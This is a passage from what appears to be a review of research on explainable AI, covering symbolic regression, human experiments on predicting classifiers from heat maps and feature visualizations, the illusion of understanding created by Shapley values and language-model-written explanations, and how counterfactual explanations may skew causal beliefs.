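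To imitate a laboratory with limited knowledge, the researchers also assumed that biologists had checked only the six genes that responded most strongly to each altered gene and knew which of those were direct targets. The attributions recovered these targets better than a random choice of genes would, but they matched the rewired networks at least as well. Like the variance ranking, they picked out genes that respond strongly without distinguishing the direct targets.

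### Building mechanisms into training

Posner and colleagues regard the orbit and single-cell results as evidence that explanation after training comes too late. They propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn mechanisms in order to make predictions. They define a mechanism as a rule and the types of variable it applies to, such as position or mass. The model would keep a library of mechanisms and combine them to describe each new system. Training would favor a small number of simple mechanisms that apply to many systems, and the model would propose experiments to decide between rival explanations. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave open whether larger predictive models might acquire the same abilities without this design.

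Symbolic regression already does part of this, because the model it produces is an equation. Vinuesa and colleagues describe two main approaches. Genetic programming, which the program PySR uses, builds formulas from simple operations, keeps the better ones and modifies them. Sparse regression, which the SINDy method uses, starts from a list of candidate terms and looks for the fewest that fit the data.

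Suppose a researcher records the position x and velocity v of a weight on a spring. Ordinary regression might give

acceleration = −4.02x − 0.49v + 0.01x² − 0.02xv

Sparse regression removes the terms with tiny coefficients and fits the rest again, giving roughly −4x − 0.5v. A physicist can recognize the pull of the spring in the first term and friction in the second. The method can't find a term missing from the list, and it needs suitable variables. If the data are a video, researchers can first train an autoencoder to compress each frame into a few numbers. For a swinging pendulum, these might be its angle and how fast the angle changes.

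Researchers have also applied symbolic regression to what a network has learned. In a simulation of turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues ran it on their probe's predictions and got an equation in which internal energy is about 1.48 times the pressure. The correct factor is 1.5. For the supernovas, which the network predicted badly, the search returned a formula with no physical meaning. The reliability of such an equation therefore depends on the predictions it was fitted to, and researchers still have to test it on new data.

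Reviewers disagree about how much symbolic regression has discovered. Vinuesa and colleagues credit sparse regression with entirely new models of turbulence, plasmas and active matter (materials whose parts move under their own power, such as swarms of bacteria). Posner and colleagues argue that most successes of equation discovery are rediscoveries of known laws in isolated systems. They also object that equation discovery looks for one law per phenomenon rather than reusable parts.

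The evidence for building structure into neural networks comes mostly from known physics. Besides the networks with short memories, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network and used it to recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. These results show that the right constraints help, but the researchers already knew which constraints were right.

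Biologists rarely have equations like Newton's to build into their models. Kendiukhov suggests that cell models should instead learn from experiments that alter genes, starting in pretraining, because such data can separate cause from correlation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested a model that had been trained on a million altered cells, though only during fine-tuning, and its attributions still recovered the regulatory links only modestly.

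## Experiments on predicting a model from visual explanations

A faithful explanation of a good model is useful to scientists only if they can learn from it. Automated tests can't measure that, so some researchers show people explanations and then ask them to predict what the model will do.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw images together with a classifier's output and, in most groups, a heat map. They tried to work out the classifier's rule and then predicted its output for new images, over three sessions. There were three tasks:

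- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had a bias. In the best-known version of this example, it recognizes wolves by the snow behind them.
- **Leaves.** The classifier sorted leaves from a paleobotanical collection, using visual cues that untrained people have trouble finding.
- **Red foxes and kit foxes.** Participants had to make sense of a classifier whose mistakes are hard to explain.

The researchers scored each method by dividing participants' average accuracy with it by the average accuracy of people who had trained without explanations. For huskies and wolves, people without explanations predicted the model's output correctly 61.6% of the time, and people with GradCAM heat maps did so 82.5% of the time, so GradCAM scored 1.34. The table's figures come from *CRAFT* (2022), which later tested its own concept-based method with the same procedure.

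| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 1 (61.6%) | 1 (75.2%) | 1 (59.9%) |
| Six heat map methods | 1.06–1.34 | 1.05–1.13 | 0.90–1.00 |
| GradCAM alone | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Concepts (*CRAFT*) | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Heat maps helped most with the bias, because someone who sees the snow highlighted in picture after picture has little left to interpret. With the foxes, no method did better than no explanation, and GradCAM, the best heat map for huskies and wolves, scored lowest of the six.

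The leaf task comes closest to scientific discovery, because participants had to learn a pattern they didn't already know. Heat maps raised their accuracy from about 75% to between 80% and 85%. The gain was real but modest, since participants could learn most of the same things about the classifier from its answers alone.

The experiment also compared these results with automated scores for faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that there was no clear link between the two, and for some tasks more faithful heat maps went with worse predictions. GradCAM and the plain gradient both passed Adebayo and colleagues' null test with random weights, but the gradient still scored only 1.06 for huskies and wolves. The six methods' maps also differ in sharpness and complexity, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

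In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concluded that heat maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. He considered two possible reasons for the failure. The classifiers may reason too differently from people, or heat maps may reveal too little, because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there.

*CRAFT* addresses the second possibility. It splits a network's internal activity into a small number of concepts, shows typical image fragments for each, and maps where each concept appears in a new image. These explanations helped most on the husky and wolf task, where heat maps already worked. Participants who saw them predicted the classifier's output correctly about 94% of the time. The method barely beat the best heat map for leaves and didn't help for foxes.

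### Heat maps with known errors

To isolate the effect of faithfulness, Baer and colleagues needed heat maps that looked alike but differed in accuracy by a known amount. They simulated everything because nobody knows the correct heat map for a real network.

Each curve had 200 points and moved up and down at random, except for a stretch 30 points long, at a random place, that contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell by eye which one determined the class. The "AI" was the rule that had produced the curve, and it always gave the right class.

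A fully correct heat map highlighted the bump. For the others, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the bump. An overlap of 70% meant a shift of nine points. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing to every map to make it resemble the output of a real attribution method. Even a fully correct map showed only where the bump was, so participants still had to look at the curve and discover that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

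The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw heat maps of only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heat maps remained visible throughout. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the heat map | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
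|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Between 70% and 55% it hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points.

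Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy may have levelled off simply because participants at 70% were already within about 4 points of guessing and could hardly do worse. Between 100% and 70%, their accuracy fell by similar amounts in each step (6.6 points and then 8.1), which would also fit a steady decline that stops at chance. Testing more levels in this range would help to distinguish the two explanations.

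It is also unclear why the 70% maps were so unhelpful, since they still covered most of the bump. They may have contained too little usable information or drawn attention to the wrong part of the curve. A group without heat maps would have helped separate these possibilities, but every group had them.

### Success without the right rule

The averages don't show how unevenly people did with perfect heat maps. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heat maps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everybody slightly worse.

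After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two researchers independently sorted the answers by whether they mentioned local peaks or valleys, and resolved disagreements by discussion. Of the 23 successful participants who saw perfect heat maps, 12 named the right rule and 2 named none. The other 9 named a wrong rule, such as the overall trend or how much the curve varied.

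Some of the 11 may have learned to recognize the right shape without being able to describe it. They would still lack the explicit principle that Ylikoski asks of scientists. Others may have understood the rule and expressed it badly, since curves without labels are hard to describe in a sentence or two. Baer and colleagues can't tell these cases apart, and suggest interviewing participants or having them think aloud.

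In the 85% group, only 8 of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted at least 16 curves correctly. A slightly inaccurate heat map can make a known rule hard to apply, but short answers that mentioned "peaks" may also have received too much credit.

Another 23 people, spread over all four groups, described only the heat map. They wrote, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas, but didn't describe the curve there. A specialist who reports that a classifier "looks at the white of the eye" has likewise identified only where it looks.

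Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including one on whether they understood how the AI worked. Averaged over the four groups, these ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most). They correlated much more strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), which suggests that they mostly reflected a general impression.

With perfect heat maps, the correlations with accuracy were somewhat higher, between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most were close to zero. Among people shown perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood the AI. With the least accurate maps, 37% still agreed, although accuracy in that group was near chance. Users of real explanation methods usually can't check how faithful an explanation is, so they can't know whether to trust their feeling of having understood it.

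Researchers still use such ratings to judge heat maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave them enough information to understand a classifier's decision and whether they trusted the classification. If the result of Baer and colleagues' experiment also holds here, these ratings measure which maps people like and are a poor guide to which ones help people predict the model.

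### A flaw in forced-choice tests

Most experiments on internal features have used a different kind of prediction. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that activated one unit of an image classifier either strongly or hardly at all. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. Guessing in this forced-choice task gives 50% accuracy.

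The experiments tested feature visualizations, synthetic images that a computer optimizes to activate a unit in a neural network as strongly as possible. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with these images. With ordinary photographs, included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and were faster and more confident. In a second experiment, people with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

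*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine models, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Scores with photographs were around 80% for every model, and newer models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier. But the test used the photographs that activated each unit most and least, and performance fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones. A high score therefore showed that people could recognize a unit's clearest examples, but not that they could predict its response in general.

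Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, that a participant can pick the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the images that hardly activate the unit all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the participant can pick the other one.

To measure the effect of this shortcut, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These carry little or no information about the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32.

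The size of the shortcut therefore depends on the model, which can distort comparisons. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret than ViT-B/32 in the earlier experiment, with 83% against 80%. But ResNet-50 is about 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

The older results are still informative, because both networks scored far above their new baselines. Borowski and colleagues also tested participants with a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones, which removes the shortcut through the reference images. Participants still chose correctly 73% of the time. People learn something from such pictures, but less than a raw score of 80% or 90% suggests.

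*ConEx* (2026) used a similar test, in which 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the best match from five candidates. They could pick up to three or none, which reduces the pressure to guess, but they could still find the answer partly by elimination.

### Locating and describing internal features

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't answer by eliminating wrong options. In one, participants show where a feature appears in a new image, and in the other, they describe what the feature is.

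The researchers tested six vision models. Two were "supervised" models, trained to classify labeled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, trained more broadly so that people can adapt them to many tasks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last layer. For each photograph in a fixed set of 559, they selected the three features that mattered most to a classifier's prediction. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

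For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, along with heat maps showing where it was active in the photographs. In the locating task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph.

To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heat map of the feature in the new photograph, which the participant couldn't see. Let p be the share of pixels with activity no higher than at the clicked spot, and let m be the share with activity no higher than the map's average. For a click on a spot with above-average activity, the score is

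s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

A click on the most active spot scores 1, and a click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th scores 0.75. Clicks on spots with below-average activity score from 0.5 down to 0 by a corresponding formula.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking wouldn't always produce that score. In the example just given, random clicks would average 0.4, because most of the image has below-average activity. People also don't click at random. The features mattered to the classification, so many of them probably lie on the main object. Someone who always clicks there might score well without understanding the features. A control with uninformative pictures, like the one the researchers used to expose the flaw in forced choice, would show how well people score without useful explanations.

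In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of a feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Nobody knows the true meaning of a feature, so the researchers used two measures in place of a correct answer. "Plausibility" is how closely the description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active, measured with an image and text model. A description paired with the wrong feature scores about 0.19. "Agreement" is how close in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

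About 440 people took part, and the analysis used roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on practice, attention and time. The table shows the location scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
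| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Of the models compared, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they had the most trouble finding those features and described them least consistently.

The contrast is smaller than it looks from the rankings, since average confidence differed by only 0.3 points between the highest and lowest models. DINOv2's last place for location also depends on the method used to draw the hidden heat maps. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different method, SigLIP came last and DINOv2 second to last. It is safer to conclude that confidence was only weakly related to performance, since its correlation was 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

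Agreement and plausibility can be misleading too. If all nine photographs show dogs on grass, participants may agree on "dog" even though the feature responds to the grass. The heat maps should reduce such errors, but neither measure would necessarily reveal them. People may also use different words for a feature that has a clear meaning.

The researchers mainly conclude that people find the features of foundation models harder to interpret than those of a supervised model of the same size. The standard supervised model scored highest for location with both kinds of heat map. But with the second kind, its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the small supervised model dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The advantage of supervised training may therefore be smaller than it appears in the main table.

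Scores were higher for models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions. This seems plausible, because people can click on and name a small region more easily than a feature spread over half the image. But six models are too few to separate the effect of this property from the effects of others that vary with it. Performance on standard vision tasks showed no significant relation to how well people understood the features, so scientists can't count on the most accurate model having features that are easier to interpret.

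The choice of features could also have affected the results, since autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model, 50% to 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match. Using only the matched features changed each model's location score by at most 3.3 points.

Automated measures are easier to run than such experiments but can't yet replace them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common ways of scoring autoencoders for vision models, such as reconstruction quality and sparsity. They also tested a language model's descriptions of the features by forward simulation, much as Simon and Zou did for proteins. None of the usual measures correlated with the forward simulation score or with one another.

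### Understanding beyond prediction

*CoAX* (2026) treats the ability to predict a model's output as a prerequisite for working well with the model, and as a basis for auditing it or learning about its subject. This is a reasonable minimum, because people who can't predict a simple simulated AI from perfect heat maps are unlikely to learn a subtle rule about eyelids from imperfect ones.

Successful predictions are harder to interpret, because people may predict a classifier's output by recognizing the object, eliminating alternatives or matching new cases to remembered ones. Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves to prevent participants from relying on prior knowledge, but nearly half of their most successful participants with perfect maps still couldn't state the rule. Locating a feature is even weaker evidence of understanding. A person who clicks on the right part of an eye has shown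 that they know where a feature is active, but not which property of that part activates it or how the model uses it.

A stricter test is to ask people to change the model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation, in which a person alters one attribute of an input so that the AI will give a different answer. In Baer and colleagues' task, this could mean redrawing part of a curve to change the model's answer from A to B. People who know the rule but can't put it into words should succeed, while those who have only learned to associate shapes with answers might fail. The test also comes closer to measuring understanding as Ylikoski defines it, the ability to answer what-if questions.

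None of these experiments tested whether people understood a phenomenon. Baer and colleagues' AI was always right, so its rule was the true rule, and participants never had to ask whether the AI had learned something spurious. The researchers propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately. This would show whether people notice when a faithful heat map reveals a bad rule, as heat maps for the husky and wolf classifier can.

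The participants also differed from scientists in ways that could matter. They were mostly lay people working online for 10 to 15 minutes, whereas a laboratory can study a model for months, measure real images and argue about the results. Experience with neural networks made no difference in Borowski and colleagues' test, but knowledge of retinas or leaves still might. An eye specialist might recognize a faint sign of disease that a lay person would miss, but might also see a familiar sign in a heat map that is wrong. Baer and colleagues accept that expertise could either compensate for errors in an explanation or make their effects worse.

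## Experiments on perceived understanding

Baer and colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding once, at the end, and found that these ratings were only weakly related to how well people predicted the AI. In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, people rate their understanding before and after trying to explain, which also shows how the attempt changes their ratings. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted this procedure to an AI model, which to their knowledge nobody had done systematically before.

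### Ratings before and after an examination

Participants played private lenders on an invented lending website. A table showed 16 loan requests, with details of each borrower and an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used seven of the details, such as credit history and number of dependents. Shapley values measured how much each of the seven raised or lowered the estimate relative to the average of 32%. The table shaded details that raised the estimate red and those that lowered it blue. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load new sets of requests, or invent a borrower and see the AI's estimate.

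Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. A rating of 1 meant that they could name the details the AI used, 4 that they knew which details mattered more, and 7 that they knew how much each value counted and how the details interacted.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107, recruited online, worked alone and first studied the AI's estimates without any explanation. Everyone then explored the shaded table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their answers next to the AI's.

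| Average self-rating after | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The Shapley values made the online participants feel that they understood more. But by the end, 72% of them and 63% of the moderated group had lowered their rating of their own understanding by at least one point.

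Six of the eight questions asked participants to place a new borrower's risk in one of five ranges, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so participants had learned only a little.

The two groups lost confidence at different points. In the moderated group, ratings fell when people wrote their explanations, as they do when people explain how zippers work. In the online group, ratings hardly changed until people saw their results. The online participants spent less than 4 minutes exploring the table, compared with almost 10 in the moderated group. On average, they were also more confident in their answers, although these were further from the AI's.

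Chromik and colleagues conclude that users of such explanations fall for the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop in ratings after writing is good evidence for this, because nobody had told the participants anything new. The drop after the results is weaker evidence, since people who learn that they got five of eight questions wrong will naturally lower their ratings. The test also required more knowledge than many participants had claimed. Someone who chose 4 claimed to know which details mattered most, which isn't enough to place a borrower's risk within a range of 20 points. No comparison group repeated the ratings without the examination.

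The Shapley values raised the ratings, but the experiment doesn't show whether they improved people's predictions, because everyone who took the test had seen them.

### From single cases to a general picture

Shapley values explain the prediction for one borrower at a time, so participants had to work out the AI's general behavior from individual cases. Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they did this, scanning the columns for colors that broke a pattern. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then loaded more borrowers and found an exception. Exceptions like this led participants to copy a borrower into the simulator and change one detail at a time.

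Participants had more trouble deciding how far their findings generalized. Some remembered a finding as a short rule, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another detail, such as gender, had contributed. Some expected each detail to push the risk steadily in one direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. All six noticed that the details interacted, but they often misjudged the strength of these interactions, which Shapley values don't show separately.

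People also draw conclusions about things an explanation doesn't cover. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: Shapley values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, they asked four questions, such as which features had mattered most and what would happen if a certain feature increased. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four.

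Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed and made assumptions to answer anyway. All nine judged a feature's importance from the size or shape of its curve, although the curve shows the effect of hypothetical changes, not how much the feature contributed to the current score. Four thought the Shapley values showed how the score would respond if a feature changed, which is the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved to be unreliable.

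Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they leave out technical details for simplicity, including some that people need to know which conclusions the explanations support. Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Participants often relied on a favorite, took the others as confirmation when they seemed consistent with it, and ignored them when they didn't.

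### Whether expertise protects

Most of these participants knew little about AI. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues instead studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The data scientists received a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP to examine it. Others had a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly from its charts.

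The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned this. One wrote about the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Just one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

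Participants caught about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as catching a problem. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, some participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. One participant who saw a scrambled SHAP chart wrote a plausible story about why education, marriage and race would lead to a high income.

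Experience helped somewhat, since Kaur and colleagues found that the more experienced data scientists showed less of this readiness to use the model. People read the additive model's charts more accurately and more confidently than SHAP's.

An eye specialist is an expert on the phenomenon being modelled, rather than on models as data scientists are. Knowledge of the subject might have helped someone notice the strange jump at age 38, or explain it away more convincingly. Neither Chromik and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues tested scientists interpreting a model of their own subject, so we can't tell from their results how vulnerable such scientists are.

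### Explanations put into words

If people misread charts, it might help to have a language model describe the charts in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this. They took seven explanations from published work, including Shapley value charts and a heat map of a circuit board, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a short text about each. The 128 online participants rated each explanation both with and without its text.

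With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding increased for all seven explanations. An earlier study with 63 people and texts written by GPT-4o gave similar results.

The experiment did not test whether participants actually understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. Gains in trust closely followed gains in perceived understanding, so if the feeling of understanding was mistaken, the added trust may have been misplaced too.

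The texts may have raised perceived understanding partly by giving participants reasons to trust the model. The researchers had instructed the language model to end with how the explanation helps real users, and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board therefore told participants that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a reason to trust the heat map, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Yet perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for the circuit board, more than for any other example. The text also gave useful guidance, such as that the map shows where the model found something unusual but not what kind of defect it is, so we can't tell from the ratings which part of the text had the effect.

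People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. They may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to impress. The measure of experience is also doubtful, because 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, which seems implausibly high for a general online sample. Some may have thought the question was about chatbots.

Researchers have been able to compare a related belief, how competent people think an AI system is, with the truth. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) used systems that answer questions about pictures and give a one-sentence reason. For half the pictures, they gave the system a gray version without telling participants, who saw the picture in color. They selected questions that the system answered correctly from the color picture and wrongly from the gray one. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another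 80 also saw the reasons.

The researchers hoped that the reasons would show people that the system couldn't see color. Instead, people who read them rated the system higher on every ability, including recognizing colors. On a five-point scale, average ratings for recognizing colors in the gray condition were 1.7 to 1.8 without reasons and 1.9 to 2.4 with them, depending on the system and the type of picture. All these ratings are low, so the reasons didn't hide the wrong answers, but they did make the limitation look slightly less serious.

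In one example, a system was given a gray photograph of a lawn and asked for the season. It answered "fall", explaining that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had presumably guessed the green from the presence of trees. Anyone who reads this explanation while looking at green trees will reasonably conclude that the system can see color. The fault lies with the explanation, which was unfaithful in a way the reader could not detect. An automated score of how closely the reasons resembled human-written ones did not reveal the problem either, since it hardly differed between the color and gray conditions.

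### Attempts to narrow the gap

Self-ratings could still help compare explanations if people preferred the ones that taught them something. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the age at which a person or couple should start claiming US Social Security to receive the most money over a lifetime. Everyone practiced on ten cases and saw the best age after each. A third also received "actionable" explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received "placebic" explanations, which only repeat the answer, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. Participants then solved ten new cases without explanations.

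| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given placebic ones. They earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people given no explanation, but the difference in error between these two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The abstract therefore somewhat overstates the result when it reports that they significantly outperformed both groups on objective measures.

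Participants were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Satisfaction isn't the same as perceived understanding, though. When asked whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases, people rated the actionable ones somewhat higher, but the data didn't establish whether there was a real difference. These ratings were also higher among people who made smaller errors in the test. But participants saw the size of their error after every test answer, so their ratings, like the last rating in the loan study, may reflect their results rather than an ability to tell when they have understood.

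Another approach is to tell people what an explanation can't show. After their interviews, Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and offers one that can. They tested this with 316 people online. Some saw only a Shapley value chart or a set of curves, with a brief note on what it showed. Others could also question a limited version of the chatbot that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and the rest had the full version.

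Afterward, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without using the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that response to those six.

| Help during practice | Shapley values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

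People might score better on these questions just by choosing "cannot tell" more often. But with Shapley values, users of the full chatbot also did better on the questions the explanation could answer, getting 80.4% right compared with 67.6% for people without a chatbot. They had evidently learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. It is less clear whether they would recognize limits nobody had pointed out to them, because the researchers had programmed the chatbot with the common mistakes from their interviews, and the test asked about much the same things.

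People rated the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, although the full chatbot more than doubled their ability to recognize what the explanations left out. With Shapley values, telling people only about the limits made them rate the explanation as less detailed. A designer who relied on these ratings might remove the warnings that prevented mistakes.

Chromik and colleagues suggest building an examination like theirs into explanation tools, so that users discover the gaps in their understanding. Most participants (85% in the moderated group and 69% online) agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their understanding of the AI, though this is also a self-rating.

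### A video from an author of every paper

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's experimental rules for 2027 still allow authors to use AI, but they require every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

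The submissions are public and carry the authors' names. This is a considerable change for the conference, since ACM STOC's *General Information* for the 2026 edition told authors to leave out their names so that reviewers wouldn't know whose work they were judging.

To make the video, authors have to produce an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, instead of just feeling that they could. Preparing it may show some authors what they haven't understood. The loan study suggests that this depends on effort, because writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding when they worked with a moderator but made little difference when they worked quickly and alone. A video is also easier to prepare for than an examination, because an author can rehearse a script written by an AI, and a reviewer can't interrupt a recording to ask what would happen to the proof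 if an assumption were dropped.

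## Experiments on counterfactuals and causal beliefs

An explanation can make people overestimate what they know about the model, and it can also give them a new belief about the world. Counterfactuals carry a particular risk of creating such beliefs, because people ordinarily use statements of the same form to talk about causes.

### "If only" statements

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes earlier research about a runner who takes a painkiller for a sprained ankle, becomes tired as a side effect and loses the race. People judge that the painkiller caused the loss if they know of another that doesn't cause tiredness. If the other painkiller also causes tiredness, they blame the first one less, because switching would have changed nothing.

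Hearing a counterfactual can also strengthen a causal belief. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, cite evidence that people who hear "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" become more inclined to think the lack of time caused the low marks. On their account, people who hear a counterfactual think of two possibilities from the start, the imagined one and what really happened, whereas people who hear a sentence with "because" at first think of only one. Causal and counterfactual thoughts can still focus on different things. After a crash with a drunk driver, people name the driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the crash could have been avoided, they tend to think of the other person taking a different route home.

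A counterfactual explanation of an AI model may not describe a cause of the outcome, because most models learn which features correlate with an outcome, not which ones cause it. A feature the model uses may be an effect of the outcome or have no causal connection to it, and the model may ignore a real cause because training favored a simpler solution. For example, a model could predict people's salaries from whether they rent a penthouse, although renting one doesn't raise their pay.

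### Office plants and penthouses

In their first experiment, Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors: education, public or private sector, hours of sleep, owning a smart watch, owning an office plant, expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, regular skiing trips and renting a penthouse. Some are plausible causes of a high salary, some seem irrelevant, and some are more likely to be effects.

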